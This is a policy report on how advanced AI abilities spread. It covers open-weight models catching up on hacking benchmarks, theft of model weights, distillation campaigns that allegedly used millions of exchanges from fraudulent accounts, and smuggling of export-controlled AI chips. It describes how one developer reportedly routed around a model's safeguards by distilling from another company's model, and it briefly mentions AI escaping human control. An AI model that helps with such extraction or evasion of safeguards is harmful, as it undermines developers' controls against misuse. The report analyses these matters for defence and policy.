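For the May estimate, Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests of different skills. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months. A near tie counted as catching up under this method. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher, the gap grew to six months.

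Epoch thinks even this may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best ones, as with Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

The July estimate comes from hacking tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has few simulated networks. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underrated them. In 2025 the gap between open-weight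 and closed models was 6 to 10 months.

One way to picture such a gap is through the length of the tasks a model can handle. In February the institute estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. A model that is *m* months behind would then handle tasks

2^(−*m*/4.7)

times as long as the best model can. That is about 55% as long for a model four months behind, and 36% for one seven months behind.

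These findings concern how quickly open-weight models caught up with closed models from before April. The institute warned that its result did not predict when they would match the sudden improvement in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. America's CAISI likewise found GLM-5.2 similar to older closed models but significantly less capable than the strongest American ones. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, using 291 tasks, estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones in hacking by about 5.7 months. The closed models it tested also did not include Mythos Preview.

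Epoch's October estimate is about GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August. Counting back from that release, the model was level with the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The underlying index, as Epoch described it in June, covers mostly exploit writing and includes some tests that are now too easy to separate the best models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on one of these tests, CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5 and a version of GPT-5.6, but trailed both on the harder ExploitBench.

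Kimi K3.1 Pro was probably the first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview. It did about as well as Mythos 5 in the AI Security Institute's November test, though that test used simulated attacks, and K3.1 Pro may be weaker at other kinds of hacking. In April, Anthropic had judged this level of ability too dangerous to release. On this evidence, anyone could download a model that had it about seven months later.

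That was faster than expected from the earlier figures. Epoch had estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have caught up with it between March and June 2027.

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic forecast that "many other AI companies" would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. That window opened only on 2 December, so it is too early to judge whether "many" was right. Moonshot had a comparable model slightly before that date, and OpenAI had one much earlier.

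A partner's head start also depended on when it got access. The launch partners had about seven months before K3.1 Pro appeared, and a little more if they had used the model before April. A water company that joined in June had about five months, although it probably needed more time than Google did.

### Using the delay to adapt

Seven months may be useful for preparing for the day criminals get an ability, though it does little to keep it from them for good. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made this case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a year before Project Glasswing. She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and improving safeguards.

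Toner distinguishes between trying to control the most advanced AI at any moment, which takes ever more chips and money to train, and trying to control a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid. A fixed ability gets cheaper every year. It may need a huge computing cluster at first, but a couple of years later it often runs on a good gaming computer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match or outperform the best models of a year earlier.

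She illustrates the problem with uranium. If the amount needed for a weapon kept shrinking, inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would later have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective. AI has developed this way, although nuclear technology has not.

Toner therefore describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between an advanced model first gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences. For hacking, this could mean helping power companies improve their security and using the best available AI to build new tools for defenders. For biological weapons, it could mean screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to make vaccines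 quickly. She presents these as examples rather than expert recommendations.

She accepts some restrictions. Keeping the newest models closed for a while lengthens the buffer, and so does better forecasting, because it lets people start preparing sooner. She has also found that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. She and those supporters then disagree mostly about what to do with the delay.

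By 2026 others had adopted much the same view. The AI Security Institute describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, and Project Glasswing put the idea into practice. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, called for urgent government action in response to Mythos Preview.

One objection is that defenders may not adapt in time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Glasswing's results support this, since the partners found flaws quickly but fixing them took much longer, and users aren't protected until they install the fixes.

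A fix can even help attackers. Firefox is open-source, so anyone can read a fix once its developers publish it, which may be some time before users receive the update. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. An attacker with a model like this can use the flaws that fixes reveal instead of finding new ones. Patching therefore has to become faster at every stage, including users restarting their computers.

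Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, disagrees and thinks open-weight models help defenders more than they help attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach, and Delangue says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. That seems right for attacks a company can block automatically, but less convincing for a small hospital whose scanner runs on software the manufacturer stopped updating years ago.

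A head start also helps some people more than others. Anthropic, a private company, decided which organisations could protect themselves first, and began with some of the richest in the world. It had a good reason, because a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it. But organisations that write their own software and were not chosen had to defend it with weaker models until their attackers had better ones.

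Toner admits that the buffer could fail in other ways. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no warning. If AI advances very fast, several dangerous abilities could arrive at once. Her argument also covers only misuse by people, and she doubts that adapting would work against AI systems that had escaped human control.

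Each new model also brings a new head start before people have finished using the last one. Mythos 5 came only two months after Mythos Preview, when most of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found in open-source software were still unfixed. If better models keep finding flaws faster than people can fix them, the backlog will grow no matter how long each head start lasts.

It may not grow forever, because a program contains a limited number of serious flaws. Curl's maintainers had already used several other AI tools, which may be why Mythos Preview found so little there. If other important software can also be left with few serious flaws, a better hacking model will have less to attack. Defending against biological threats has no such end point, since nobody can repair the human body the way Mozilla repairs Firefox, and a vaccine against one virus may do nothing against the next.

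## Theft, distillation and independent development

Anthropic let only selected organisations use Mythos Preview, but other developers had comparable models within months. A closed model's abilities can spread without its developer's consent if someone steals the weights, trains another model on its outputs, or independently develops one as capable.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, outside the developer's control. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of security, each based on the attackers it should keep out.

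| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One expert, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
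| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Developers have to defend against 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Nevo and colleagues advised developers to keep the weights on a few closely guarded systems and give fewer employees access. They thought nobody could reach the fifth security level yet, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Two years later, experts were still working out what that level requires, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only a first version.

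The size of a model's weights makes them harder to steal. Answers to users are tiny by comparison, so a developer can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the model and still send answers out. Anthropic began doing this in 2025. At 10 megabits per second, copying a file as big as Kimi K3's would take two weeks instead of a few hours, giving the developer much more time to notice the theft.

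The security of the leading developers is hard to judge. In *Security*, a talk that the research group FAR.AI put online, a specialist said that developers do not publicly state their security level and that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale to recommend how well developers should guard a model with a given dangerous ability, but these recommendations are targets rather than measures of current security. Anthropic has its own scale, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, places that model under the company's third standard. Anthropic wrote this standard to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not a government that singles the company out, though such governments have the most to gain. The standard is roughly equivalent to RAND's third level.

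The known thefts involved older models or other secrets. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 from people Meta had approved. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of the French developer's early customers leaked an older model in January 2024. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems that hold its models. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly involved with companies in China.

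No developer has publicly confirmed that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a developer may not notice the copying, and a government that had stolen a model would want to use it quietly. Criminals probably have less reason to try than they did in 2024, since they can now download free models only months behind the leading closed ones.

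### What a model's answers give away

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, distinguishes this authorised use from distillation against the developer's wishes.

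The student's developer collects prompts *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ and the teacher's answers *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ. It then adjusts the student's weights, *θ*, to reduce

*L*(*θ*) = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ; *θ*)

where *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ; *θ*) is the probability that the student would give the teacher's answer to that prompt. The more likely the student is to answer as the teacher did, the smaller *L* becomes. With enough prompts, *L* is lowest when the student gives each answer exactly as often as the teacher would. The student then behaves like the teacher on prompts of that kind, though nobody has seen the teacher's weights.

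A model's answers are valuable for training another model because a good solution is much harder to find than to imitate. A model may have learned to repair large programs through millions of failed attempts during training, and a student model that sees only the successful repairs can skip most of those failures. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning teaches a student more than the answer alone, so Anthropic and OpenAI hide or summarise it.

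A company that sells access to a model has to give customers useful answers, and customers can use any of those answers to train another model. A single question seldom shows whether a customer intends to do this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that distillation campaigns stand out by their volume and repetition, when hundreds of accounts keep sending prompts that target the same narrow skill.

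### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

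Google made a similar complaint that month. One campaign sent Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used some 25,000 fake accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude since April, Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

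Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers. The last column gives a daily average because the periods differ.

| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
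| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of secretly owning a service that resold access to American models.

These totals measure unauthorised use better than distillation, because some of the exchanges may never have become training data. Anthropic says Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, nearly 300,000 times in ten days. Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges, but Anthropic does not say how many. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work on its own AI systems.

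OpenAI's disclosure on 30 September was smaller. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. It had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it says it stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence. Anthropic has said more about how it identified the companies, for example that some account details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But outsiders cannot check this, and both OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse.

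The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not answer questions from *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, in June. The newspaper's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

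Governments have done little beyond exchanging accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distillation. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too. According to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), the ministry also promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

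Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, notes that American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation. The practice breaks the American companies' terms of service, but a contract is difficult to enforce against a developer in China, especially one that signed up under a false name.

### How much distillation narrows the gap

The American agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, CyberScoop reports, but no published figures establish that. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures give the number of exchanges but don't measure what the companies gained from them. Anthropic has a further interest in the claim because it supports limits on chip exports, and it can use distillation to explain China's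 progress without conceding that those limits have failed.

*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that the benefits are real but uneven. A developer with no training process of its own for a skill can improve enormously by distilling from the model that is best at it. Most distillation is more mundane, such as using a strong model to clean up existing data. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly banned its researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If so, its managers believed that distillation saves time, but not that a company needs it to compete.

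Kimi K3 did well on general tests but was much weaker than the leading American models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned mostly from Claude's answers would have seen few examples of hacking. The British and American testers had switched off some safeguards in the American models, which revealed abilities that a distiller could not easily have reached.

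This is plausible but unproven, and Anthropic's own experiments are evidence against it. Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in hacking or biology even when the answers it learned from contained little about either, because general reasoning carries over. Both claims could be partly right if distillation passes on some hacking ability but less than direct practice would. Moonshot may also have spent less effort on hacking than on other skills.

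Dates also limit how much Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model, could have contributed to K3. The American agencies allege that Moonshot used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). But Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days when K3 became available on 16 July, because Anthropic had switched it off for most of the previous month. Moonshot could therefore have used this data only in the last stages of training, which is when the agencies allege it did. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models. Distillation from Opus could still have helped K3 a great deal.

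Z.AI's case is stronger evidence that distillation can pass on hacking skill. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.AI tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to another American company's leading model. Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Fable's safeguards seem to have worked, but they could not protect other companies' models. A distilled model also does not inherit the safeguards of the original, so its developer has to add new ones.

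But distillation cannot be the whole explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in November, and as of September Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil either Mythos model. Moonshot must have got that ability another way, through general reasoning distilled from weaker models, its own training, or both.

Better evidence of how much distillation matters may come in 2027. EconoTimes reports that new safeguards had cut the data distillers obtained by 90% to 99%, according to Anthropic's early results from October. If Chinese models keep pace anyway, distillation was probably less important than the American agencies believe. But even a 99% cut would have left Alibaba with about 1.5 million exchanges from its three-month campaign, and Anthropic has found that a student model can improve significantly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

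The safeguards also burden honest customers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains a change in how outside programs must handle records of Claude's reasoning, which forced some developers to rewrite their software. Anthropic also says its filters may block under 0.1% of harmless requests, which could still mean up to a million blocked out of every billion.

### Working it out again

Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched its first version at hacking. Training a leading model takes months, so OpenAI can hardly have learned how to do this from Mythos Preview. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* argues that the hacking abilities of the newest models continue a long trend. When several companies are following the same trend, keeping one company's model secret does not hold back the others.

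AI developers progress together partly because they share much of the same knowledge. In 2017 eight Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Leading American companies now publish less about their methods, but they gain little by hiding a technique that a competitor is about to publish. Chinese developers still publish a good deal, as Moonshot did with K3.

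A company that avoids distillation can still acquire a competitor's expertise by hiring its researchers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2025 ByteDance hired Yonghui Wu, who had spent 17 years at Google, to lead AI research. Trade-secret law forbids departing employees to take documents, as Ding did, but they still remember what they learned. Those who worked on a leading model also know which experiments failed, and companies rarely publish those. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor.

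A later RAND report extends the five security levels to this kind of knowledge, which it calls algorithmic insights. A developer can keep its weights in one guarded place, but the insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and limiting how fast data can leave a building doesn't protect an idea that fits on one page.

Even someone who learns no details can benefit from knowing that a thing is possible. Suppose a project costs *C*, has a probability *p* of success, and would be worth *V* if it succeeded. It is worth trying when

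*p* × *V* > *C*

Suppose a training method costs $1 billion to develop and has a 10% chance of working. A company should try it only if success would be worth more than $10 billion. If a competitor then announces a model that clearly uses such a method, the chance might rise to 50%, and success would need to be worth only a little over $2 billion. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had the same advantage because they knew that a bomb would work.

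OpenAI's o1 had a similar effect. Its release in September 2024 showed that a model could solve much harder problems if it learned to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of that reasoning and did not explain the training in detail. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, and published its weights and method. One version had learned to reason by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, without studying worked examples. Within days a small team at Berkeley reproduced the basic result in a tiny model that played a number game, for about $30.

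DeepSeek may not have developed R1 wholly independently. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that Microsoft's researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. But the Berkeley result shows how cheaply others could repeat the central idea once somebody had published it.

### How far secrecy can slow each route

When a model is sold to the public, secrecy works better against theft than against distillation or independent development. The weights are one large file, the developer chooses where to keep it, and each higher level of security reduces the number of attackers who could steal it. A determined major power might still succeed, but it would have to spend a great deal, and the model it got might soon be out of date.

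Distillation is harder to stop because the developer is selling what a distiller wants. Identity checks, filters and hiding the model's reasoning can make distillation slower and more expensive. To prevent it almost completely, a developer has to restrict who uses the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot use, although a thief could still steal its weights.

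Secrecy is least effective against independent development. It might delay a competitor by some months if the missing idea is unusual and few people know it, but the delay ends when one of those people changes jobs or someone else has the same idea. The cost of research and training, which independent developers still have to pay themselves, holds back far more companies than secrecy does.

Blocking one route also makes the others more attractive. A company that can no longer distil Claude may spend more on its own research, or its government may help it steal. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that China's methods include ordinary espionage as well as distillation, and that they tend to escalate until state security agencies are heavily involved. So developers need to protect their weights better as they make distillation harder. Guarding the weights has little effect on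 customers, but keeping research secret also hides it from outside scientists who might find a dangerous flaw.

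## AI chips as the scarce input

No matter how a company gets an advanced model, it needs chips to run the model and many more to train the next one. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues argue that hardware is therefore an unusually good place for a government to intervene.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

A large training cluster is hard to hide because it draws so much power. Whoever holds the chips can keep other people from using them, and even a hacker who breaks into a data centre can use its chips only until the owner notices. Officials can also count chips, and if they know how many a company has and how fast each one is, they can estimate the largest model it could train.

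The chips also come from very few companies. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that Nvidia designed more than 90% of data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML made these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

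*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they come in whole units with serial numbers. But ordinary businesses buy chips by the million, while there is little commercial demand for plutonium.

### Four years of American export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. The rule blocked Nvidia's A100 and H100, so Nvidia launched two versions that complied, the A800 and H800, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). These exchanged data more slowly but were still very fast at arithmetic. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, on about 2,000 H800s. In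 October 2023 BIS closed this loophole by basing the restrictions on arithmetic speed alone, both in total and relative to the chip's area.

The policy has changed direction several times since then. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how the short-lived January 2025 rule that covered closed models' weights also sorted countries into three tiers, with preferential access for 18 close allies. The Trump administration dropped that rule. It also blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, in April 2025, but agreed in July to allow them again.

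In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing licence applications to export chips such as the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The H200 is better than the H100, which the 2022 rule was meant to keep out of China. The new rule, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive and requires the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

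Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that H200 sales help Chinese developers through a shortage but don't seem to have weakened China's push to make its own chips. A main argument for allowing the sales was that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

In November 2026 the US government tightened its chip export rules again. Chinese companies that could not buy a chip had been able to rent one in another country (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). The new rule treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, and companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) adds that exporters now need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,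 Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on.

Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders of both chambers agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would impose a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the defence bill's text, including three chip measures, on 8 December, and that the House could vote that week.

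The controls have probably helped keep China well behind in computing power. Gomes cites Epoch AI's 2025 finding that the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. These figures cover only the clusters Epoch could identify, and a company with smuggled chips has a strong reason to hide them.

### How many chips get through

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

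By then prosecutors had brought several cases. Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of a California server company, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026) describes that case and cites an estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. It notes that investigators pieced these cases together from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards.

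The research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry, has a much higher figure. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Sastry and colleagues' estimate for a large cluster implies 1.25 kilowatts per chip, which would mean about 1.2 million chips. The number would be lower if many were newer models, which use more power.

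Part of their evidence comes from customs records. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there, so most of these machines must have gone through other countries. Many could be ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, the price of a machine full of AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the value at $11 billion or more in 2026.

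Customs records don't show which chips were in a server or whether the seller had a licence, so this figure is an estimate. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is indisputable that chips are reaching China but that nobody knows how many.

Chip sellers have had little reason to investigate their resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers aren't liable for what a reseller does unless they know it plans to divert the chips. They aren't allowed to deliberately avoid finding out, but BIS has to police many small resellers around the world with a small budget and outdated technology.

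Once chips have arrived, the government seldom gets them back. In May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply a company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is. But Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* notes that data centres that had already received chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice. The chips are also durable. Staff at an American research centre replaced about 0.45% a year of one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, so smuggled chips will probably become outdated long before they wear out.

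### Checking where a chip is

American officials have secretly put trackers in some chip shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in a crate is no longer useful once the chips are unpacked, so later checks have to rely on inspectors or on the chips themselves.

Inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the allegations, the real servers had already gone to China, so the conspirators set out non-working dummies with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and one defendant pretended to be an assistant from a local law firm. Nuclear inspectors also have to watch for dummy fuel.

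A dummy could not pass a check based on timing. An advanced AI chip contains a secret key that identifies it. A computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message, and the chip uses its key to send back a reply that no other chip could produce. If the reply arrives after time *t*, the chip's distance from the server, *d*, is at most

*d* = *c* × *t* ÷ 2

where *c* is the speed of light, 300,000 kilometres a second. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip isn't there or anywhere else on Chinese soil that has large data centres. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the check doesn't reveal a chip's exact location or the data it is processing.

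Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and seldom in a straight line, so an honest customer in Malaysia with a poor connection might fail a 10-millisecond test. A 25-millisecond limit would help that customer, but a chip in Hainan with a direct fibre line to Singapore could also pass, because the round trip would take about 20 milliseconds. Placing more landmark servers closer to customers would allow a stricter limit.

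Somebody could also break into a landmark server and falsify its measurements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the main security problem to be that someone could extract a chip's key, because a computer in Malaysia could then respond in place of a chip in China. A smuggler can also disconnect a chip, in which case officials would know that it had stopped responding but not where it was.

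The check would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to write and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Researchers have built a rough version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version, which will be optional for customers and start with Blackwell chips.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking customers to send randomly chosen chips to the nearest American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. A request for 30 chips would have a 96% chance of exposing a customer who had sold a tenth of its chips. Embassies would need secure storerooms and staff who could recognise a fake chip.

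More ambitious mechanisms would limit what a chip can do. Sastry and colleagues discuss restricting the connections between chips, so that nobody could join enough of them to train a large model, and requiring several parties to approve a large training run before it starts. The second idea resembles a nanofactory that needs signatures from several countries. One proposed device, FlexHEG, would sit beside the chip and enforce such rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that it would take one to two years to develop a version that confirms location and another year to produce it and fit it to existing chips. Somebody would first have to find those chips, and smuggled ones would be the hardest to find.

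### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory for exported chips. Within a year of the bill's passage, the Commerce Department would have to require exported advanced chips to include a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. A House committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, and in November legislators were considering it and two other chip bills for inclusion in the defence bill.

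The department could choose the mechanism. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections would satisfy the bill and need not be unannounced. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the objection is sound, because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's campaign page supporting the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, says the bill explicitly doesn't require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip working in the wrong place. A smuggled chip would therefore keep working after officials knew it was missing.

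The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

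CSET expects location checks to give investigators useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention. It suggests letting companies try different methods before BIS chooses one, and having a certified outside body, rather than the chip sellers, run the landmark servers.

### How few chips it takes to run a model

Export controls are aimed at people who need thousands of chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, and an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding them takes

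1,560 ÷ 141 ≈ 11.1

or at least 12 chips. Twelve would leave 132 gigabytes for working memory, which holds the user's text and the results of earlier calculations. Since servers usually contain eight chips each, most users would need two servers with 16 chips.

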